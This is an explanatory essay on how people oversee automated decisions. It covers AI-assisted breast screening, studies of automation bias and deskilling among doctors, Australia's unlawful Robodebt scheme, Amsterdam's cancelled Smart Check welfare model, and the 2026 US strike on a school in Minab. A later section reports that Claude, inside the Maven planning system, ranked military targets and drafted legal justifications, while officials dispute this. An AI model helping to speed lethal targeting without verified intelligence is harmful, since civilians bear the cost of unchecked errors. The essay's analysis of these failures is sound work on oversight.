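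The radiologists were experienced, and the AI's scores helped them focus their effort where it was most useful. Fourteen of the 16 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Scans that scored 10 went to two readers. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 of these scans, compared with about one in 5,000 scans that scored 1 to 7. In the European experiment, by contrast, each recruiter and loan officer decided alone, however likely a mistake was.

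The researchers even hoped that the scores would influence the radiologists, expecting low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. This influence helps only if the scores are accurate. In earlier studies of the same version of the program, only 45% of interval cancers had received the top score, so under MASAI's rules only one radiologist would have read the scans for more than half of them.

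Transpara was also a licensed product, with American approval and the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the European Union (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Sánchez writes that even in medicine, researchers seldom track how well systems perform in use. A trial also tests only one version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a licensed program on past mammograms. The older one gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, with no improvement for interval cancers. This change was for the better, but in a programme like MASAI any change in scoring alters which women get a second reader. Lång and colleagues planned to keep the trial's mammograms so that they could test later versions on them.

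### When the advice is wrong

Transpara was a good guide to which scans contained cancer, but other researchers have deliberately given doctors bad advice. In an experiment described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the scans with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice, because real screening programs make far fewer errors and no patient's care depended on the answers.

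AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 scans with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen scans with an unusually high number of AI errors. But it points to a weakness in the Swedish method, where only one radiologist reads a low-scoring scan. One alternative, used in the screening study ScreenTrustCAD, is to hide the AI's results from the radiologists, so that a low score can't influence them, and send every high-scoring scan to a joint meeting.

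Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. In three of the cases, one group received advice containing serious errors that the researchers had inserted, and that group reasoned significantly less accurately. Because all the doctors were trained, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

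Another idea is for the AI to give no advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time with inaccurate AI advice. Withholding the uncertain predictions raised this to 55%, but the clinicians then missed more patients who needed treatment. The experiment tested the effect of inaccurate advice, so it gives little evidence about whether an AI that is usually right does more good than harm.

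Newer evidence shows that AI can raise doctors' average accuracy while misleading them in some cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly without a language model and 82.6% with one. When physicians had the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, they kept their answer 92% of the time if the model's advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. They also accepted correct advice more often when it had a citation (77% compared with 34%). Physicians seem to have treated citations largely as a reason to trust the advice rather than as a way to check it. However, the model's answers with and without citations may also have differed in other ways.

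### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A doctor who always works with AI may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that highlights them, and then used it in some examinations but not others.

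Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* reports results for 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, that rate fell to 22.4% in examinations without AI (145 of 648) and 25.3% in examinations with it.

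The study does not prove that the AI caused the decline, because the researchers compared two periods and different patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that they did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the later rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed per examination. The researchers called their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it.

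A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after it, a difference well within the margin of error. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from the start.

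The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest decline, and some of its inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, has also raised the possibility that earlier colonoscopy trials made AI look better than it was, because doctors in the comparison group had already lost some skill through using it. The same could have happened in MASAI, where radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI. There is little sign that it did, since the group without AI had 5.1 cancers found per 1,000 women in the safety analysis, about the same as the programme's usual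 rate of 5. But women joined the trial over only 20 months, and skills could fade over a longer period.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. The letter does not test either proposal. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to adopt AI-supported breast screening. Once all the radiologists in a region use it, the region can detect a loss of skill only if they still read some scans without AI.

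## Welfare agencies in Australia and Amsterdam

A government that automates part of its welfare system can decide beforehand which results would make it stop, as the Swedish breast-screening team did for its trial. From 2015 to 2019, Australia used an automated system, widely known as Robodebt, to claim money from welfare recipients based on an unlawful calculation. The government persisted despite objections from lawyers, staff and tribunal members. In 2023, Amsterdam tested an AI model that selected welfare applications for investigation, found that it did no better than the city's own staff, and cancelled it within months.

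### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt applied a fixed rule and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the usual modern sense. It is still a useful test of oversight because anyone who read the rule could have understood it, so technical complexity cannot explain why the scheme lasted so long.

Australian welfare law bases a person's benefit on what they earn in each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, compared the income that recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which a mismatch made an overpayment seem likely. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply payment details. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine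 Holmes, described this process in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Robodebt removed the officer from most cases. The department sent recipients a letter with an income figure from the tax office and told them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the figure without knowing how the department would use it, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and recalculated their benefit as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Officers had sometimes averaged income before, but "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to a passage of the Commission's report quoted by Law Society Journal.

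Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. To keep the sums simple, the full benefit in this example is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
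| Benefit paid | none | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | none | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none | A$175 |

The person declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging produces an overpayment of A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,525 in total, and the 10% penalty that the department routinely added brings the bill to A$6,077.50. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid it while claiming benefit for half the year, would have the same yearly income of A$26,000 but would actually owe the A$5,525. An officer could not tell these two people apart from the yearly figure, but could do so by asking the employer for pay records. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method is especially unsuitable for people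 without standard full-time hours and for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

The department launched the full online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as its officers had previously handled in a year. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. These figures come from the longer extract in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and many people no longer had the payslips to disprove it, because the claims went back about five years and the department's website had advised keeping payslips for six months.

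### Why the warnings failed

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation, and he agreed that they should develop it further. By early March, officials had drafted a version for Cabinet that left out averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Ministers on that committee could have stopped Robodebt, but the proposal they received did not mention the legal doubts.

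In January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that staff had also warned that computer matching would produce wrong debts. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the worker added that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients had already supplied. These officers had the skill and often the evidence to find the errors, but they had no authority to use that evidence. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, took under 15 minutes to dictate a reply to the journalist, which did not address the wrong debts.

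That same month the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, was examining the scheme. The Department of Social Services supplied a new legal opinion from an in-house lawyer, who thought averaging acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no law to support this. The department withheld the 2014 advice until the Ombudsman pressed for it. Officials then claimed that the scheme had changed since 2014 because recipients could now correct the figures, although this had always been part of the plan. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. Officials had deceived the Ombudsman's office, but that only partly explains its conclusion. By then the office had both legal opinions, which contradicted each other, and the Commission found that the department's account of the difference made no sense.

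The tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions did identify the error. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts that Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled against averaging in March 2017. Many similar rulings followed at the tribunal's lower level, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But a ruling there settled only one person's debt, so the department could cancel that debt and keep issuing others. The Commission later recommended that officials set up a system to alert senior staff to important rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. Crikey reported that the government had also sidelined an independent body that oversaw the tribunal.

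In September 2019, almost five years after the first legal advice, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging broke the law. In November the government announced it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. Recipients could have gone to court earlier, but few people on benefits can afford a lawsuit over a few thousand dollars, and the notices gave them little basis for a challenge. A class action, in which many people sue together, solved the problem of cost, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

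### Repayment and reform

Holmes called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had been dishonest to hide its lack of legal basis, and that no outside body that might have stopped it had hindered it. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them. The department sometimes responded by reviewing the individual case, but never the scheme.

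The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The class action added about A$112 million, paid in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. According to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025), that settlement covered only interest, and about half the victims would have got less than A$100. The claimants' lawyers appealed, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. It also agreed to pay up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs, for a total of up to A$548.5 million. Late registration for a share closed on 15 May 2026.

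Holding individuals to account took longer and achieved less. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) reported on six people the Royal Commission had referred for investigation. It found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use their most important admissions.

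The Royal Commission made 56 numbered recommendations, and the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepts all of them, some only in principle. A further, unnumbered recommendation would end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet papers such as the one that omitted averaging. The anti-corruption commission says the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The recommendations on automation were weaker, since the Royal Commission asked the government only to "consider" a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. After the report came out, Community Legal Centres Australia complained that debt letters were still hard to understand and that computers still made some decisions that cut off people's payments.

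### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over an algorithm that tax authorities had used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. They had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. It gave its code and documents to journalists from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains their story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the calculations.

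When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, call the applicant in or visit their home. Payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that there would be fewer investigations and a larger share of them would find something wrong. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

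Smart Check flagged applications for investigation, but employees decided who received benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision. Only the first could spare an innocent applicant the investigation. Staff were also trained on automation bias.

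In 2022 the city tested the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the model had no information about nationality, it was about 30% more likely to flag applicants wrongly if they lacked Dutch citizenship, and nearly twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality. These differences probably arose because it used characteristics that vary between groups. The same tests showed that the caseworkers were biased in a different direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch citizens more often than others.

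Whether the model was unfair, and to whom, depended on the measure. In Lighthouse's figures, the original version flagged about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly, and about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants therefore faced a greater risk of an unnecessary investigation. But 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged had done nothing wrong, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure the model was harsher on the Dutch. Because it flagged a much larger share of non-Dutch applicants, it could not be equal on both measures unless it flagged no one wrongly. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it cared most about the harm of needless investigations.

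To reduce the difference between nationalities, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and they did the reverse among applications that had been in order. The correction removed almost all of the difference, but it widened the gap on the measure the city had not chosen and made the model more biased against full-time parents. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

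The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age, but in March 2022 they asked it to abandon the project. They argued that the project affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the plan, and the city went ahead.

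### The pilot

For about three months in mid-2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The training data was part of the cause. More than half of the past cases in it had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the model greatly overestimated how common problems were. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold for flagging would have fixed this.

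The bias in the pilot was harder to explain. The model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22% more often than men, the opposite of the earlier test. With so few applications, some of this may have been chance. For example, if there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. If it wrongly flagged several times as many people, chance would be a much less likely explanation. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse says they did not, so the city could not directly compare the bias of the two methods.

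Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, refused, and in late November 2023 he told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said a biased pilot would have been very difficult for him to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

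### Safeguards that come before the reviewer

The two cases suggest that some of the most important checks take place before any reviewer opens a file. The basic one is whether the law allows the decisions being made. A reviewer who checked every Robodebt sum for arithmetic errors would have approved unlawful debts, because the rule itself was wrong. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation, and that any legal advice on the point go to Cabinet with it. This would not prevent an unfair law, but it would force a government to propose one openly. The Commission thought that a law permitting averaging would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and among the public.

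Pilots help only if somebody evaluates them and acts on the result. In Australia's 2015 pilot, only about 40% of recipients made contact. The Commission calculated from this that about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Managers were counting completed reviews and money saved, which would not reveal false debts. Amsterdam measured the accuracy and bias of Smart Check in a trial before it affected anyone. The city's public reporting was less thorough. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and better at its task than staff. A city that wants a pilot to decide whether it uses a system should also state in advance how large a difference between groups would make it stop, and test enough applications to detect a difference of that size.

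The people affected may notice problems that officials overlook. The Australian department consulted no outside welfare groups when it designed Robodebt. The main body representing welfare charities wrote to the minister in December 2016 about the inaccurate averaging, the penalty and the missing records, but the system was already running. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council early and changed the design in response, but the Participation Council's advice to abandon the project was not binding. The elected city council had even less influence, since members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The Green councillor Elisabeth IJmker felt that the city was informing them, not asking them. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* calls the Participation Council's input "valuable" but doesn't mention that the Participation Council had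 opposed the project.

Finally, somebody must be able to cancel the whole system and have a reason to do it. In Australia, the tribunal could cancel individual debts, and the Ombudsman could only investigate and report. Ministers could have ended the scheme at any time, but they were already counting on its savings and had defended it in public. Groot Wassink faced a much easier decision. Amsterdam expected to save €2.4 million a year, did not yet depend on the model, and knew how the childcare scandal had ended. The researcher Ben Green has proposed that agencies publicly justify an algorithm before they adopt it, when cancelling is easiest.

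### Whether such projects should start at all

Some critics think Amsterdam should never have reached a pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, acknowledges that it used every recommended safeguard, but considers the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government may legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do. He also argues that correcting for one group leaves others unprotected, so a model that is fair to migrants on average may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. In the pilot, removing one bias did not prevent others, which supports his argument. Amnesty International also opposes using AI in social services. *Automatically disadvantaged*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study in which a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in such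 systems only slightly.

Defenders of the model reply that human caseworkers are biased too. When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose own record showed bias against women and Dutch citizens, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, regards the return to caseworkers as a decision in its own right. In *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, the city emphasises that people make every welfare decision and that a second person checks each one. But as the hiring experiments showed, a second person who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice that women are flagged too often.

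De Zwart's objection to judging people by the past behaviour of others also applies to an experienced caseworker's hunches. An agency that cannot investigate everybody could choose people at random, which would spread needless investigations evenly but find fewer mistakes. Until 2007, Amsterdam did not have to choose, because it visited the home of every applicant. The critics' stronger argument is that the model was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications involved fraud and even a fair and accurate model would have had little to find. De Zwart suggests building an algorithm to search for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Its mistakes would matter much less, since a person it wrongly picked out would receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

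## The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit a working primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People had reviewed the target and made the final decision to fire. But the record they relied on still described the school as part of a military base, and they had only days to approve more than 1,000 targets with the help of an AI-based planning system. Unlike Australia's wrongful charges, which could be repaid, the strike could not be undone, so any check on the decision had to work before the launch.

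The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. Most of what the public knows about the investigation comes from officials who took part in it and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose September account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). CNN and The New York Times quoted other unnamed officials earlier in the year, and a United Nations fact-finding mission published its own findings in September. These sources agree that the Americans relied on outdated information in the strike, but they differ on who could have caught the mistake.

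Reports also differ on the number of dead. The prosecutor in Minab gives a final count of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths in total. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The US government had not confirmed any toll when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* appeared in March.

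### How a school stayed on a list of military sites

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stands on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images examined by Human Rights Watch (2026) show that between February and September 2016 a wall went up between the school and the rest of the compound, and the school gained its own street entrance with no security post. Bloomberg reports that this work ended in 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Amnesty International (2026) published an image from December 2025 that shows people in front of the building. The school also had a website and used social media.

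American planners took their information from a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, which still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and wrote a note about them, but in a separate system that did not feed the main database, so the planners never received it. Much like the Australian tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt, the analyst could see the error but had no way to correct it at its source.

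The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, explains why such errors last. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors had already criticised the system in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Officials reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. In a letter, Senator Kaine's office complains that officials kept revalidating the building as a legitimate target even after the analyst had raised doubts.

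### How the school became a first-day target

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, made the Revolutionary Guard's navy a high-priority target. Staff loaded the Minab site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and the system's recommendations for the first day included it.

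Maven is a software platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and radar, so that staff can plan strikes in one place. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior US officials said the military used Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to minutes.

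Accounts conflict on what Claude, the language model inside Maven, did. Its maker, Anthropic, was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over Claude's military use. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) said it did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers. None of these accounts establishes that AI first proposed the school. The site was already in the military's records, and the error was older than Maven.

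After Maven's recommendation, the target still had to pass through what the military calls the kill chain, the series of steps from intelligence to launch. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders normally all take part. According to The New Indian Express, investigators found that confidence in the target's classification as military stayed high at every stage.

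### What the reviewers could see

Having several reviewers helps much less when they all rely on the same record. Suppose five people each have a 50% chance of noticing that a site is no longer military. If they use different evidence and err independently, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. If they all trust the same database entry, five reviewers are hardly better than one. When that entry wrongly lists a school as a naval base, a lawyer can judge correctly that a naval base is a lawful target and still approve an attack on the school.

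*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers who said that human reviewers normally look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. But a new wall is often noticeable only through such a comparison, so the reviewers of the Minab target had little reason to request one. The former officers were describing usual practice and did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison for Minab.

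The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall, the painted building and the football pitch had appeared, and it may have contained signs of a school, depending on its quality. The reviewers' confidence that they already knew what the building was would then explain more of the mistake than the age of the images.

Other safeguards might have brought in different evidence. The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

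The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian harm. It had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, based on a mistaken identification, killed 10 civilians. The teams check that targets are really military, help draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools, and suggest smaller weapons (Michigan Public, 2026). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut their numbers by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from 10 people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. The officials cited by Bloomberg could not say whether one would have exposed the mistake.

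### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the Pentagon's data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. If Palantir's description is right, the staff mistook the absence of a warning for a sign that someone or something had checked the data. This is a form of automation bias, although Maven did not give them false information about what it checked.

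CNN's sources gave a different account in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". According to CNN's report, republished by Egypt Independent, senior commanders made that decision as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

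The two accounts can both be true if they describe different people or different software. Staff may have trusted Maven to flag old data while their superiors dismissed warnings from a database. Better alerts would help staff who never received a warning, but they would not stop commanders from overriding a correct one, which is the reverse of automation bias.

### Review time when targets multiply

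American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. To illustrate the effect on reviewers, this calculation uses the real size of Central Command's civilian-harm team before and after the cuts, but the working hours are invented. It assumes each member can spend 12 hours a day for three days checking targets.

| Targets to check | Time for each target, team of 10 | Time for each target, team of one |
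|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 hours 36 minutes | about 22 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 22 minutes | about 2 minutes |

Ten people checking 100 targets could compare satellite images, search for local websites and ask an analyst about anything strange, but one person checking 1,000 could do little more than open each file.

More targets also mean more mistakes to catch. Suppose 1% of proposed targets are wrongly classified, and reviewers catch 80% of these errors when they have plenty of time but only 30% when hurried. With 100 targets and plenty of time, there would be one error on average and a 20% chance that it survives review, or 0.2 expected wrong strikes. With 1,000 targets and hurried review, there would be 10 errors on average and seven would survive, so ten times as many targets would produce 35 times as many wrong strikes.

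When software prepares a target list in minutes, commanders could spend the time it saves on checking the targets. They could also sort targets by risk, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did when it sent the highest-scoring scans to two radiologists. A target with old intelligence, close to homes or a school, would get a longer review than a missile launcher photographed that morning. The warnings in CNN's account could have been used to sort targets this way. But before the war on Iran, the order for a very large opening attack set the number of targets, and the reviewers had to fit their work into the time left.

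The military case for this speed is that a launcher may move within the hour, and a slower attack would have given Iran time to fire back. That case is much weaker for a building that had been in the database for over a decade. Planners could have checked it months earlier, or left it for the second week of the war.

### Why the rule on human judgment was satisfied

The Pentagon's main rule on AI and weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The 2023 version requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and to weapons that pursue targets an operator has selected. It does not cover systems that are not weapons.

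On paper, the Minab strike raised no problem under this rule. The Tomahawk cruise missile that hit the school does not choose its own target, and Maven is planning software. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI helps staff process information while humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the age of the intelligence behind it, because what counts as "appropriate" can vary with the situation. It was written mainly to stop weapons from acting on their own, and the missile in Minab struck the target people had set for it.

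The laws of war are more demanding, because they concern the quality of the check as well as who makes the decision. Human Rights Watch explains that an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The UN mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the school's status, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime.

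"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires, and the mission's report is not binding, though Hindustan Times notes that it could become evidence in international courts. The State Department did not consider the report credible. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly, quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. Neither response explains why verification was not feasible. Since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, an internet search might have been enough.

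### Whether AI was to blame

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that analysts had overlooked changes in the images and that nobody had added public information about the school to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Officials also told The New York Times that month that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, was the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that the system grew out of. He later told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

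These arguments are a convincing explanation of where the error began. They are less helpful in explaining why it went uncorrected, which Bloomberg's sources stressed in September after months of work on the inquiry. Maven's weak image recognition, which critics cite (about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, in Pentagon data published in 2024), matters little here because the site came from an existing list. The faulty entry might have led to the same strike without any AI. The Kabul strike shows that American forces could misidentify a target well before Maven became central to their planning.

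Maven seems to have contributed in two ways. It made a very large first-day target list practical, and some staff wrongly believed it was checking intelligence. Both depended on people's decisions, but requiring a person to approve each strike would not have prevented either.

### More AI to check the intelligence

Since the strike, Palantir has added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it, including inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures. Some targeting experts also want software that checks targets against public services such as Google Maps and refers any conflict to a person.

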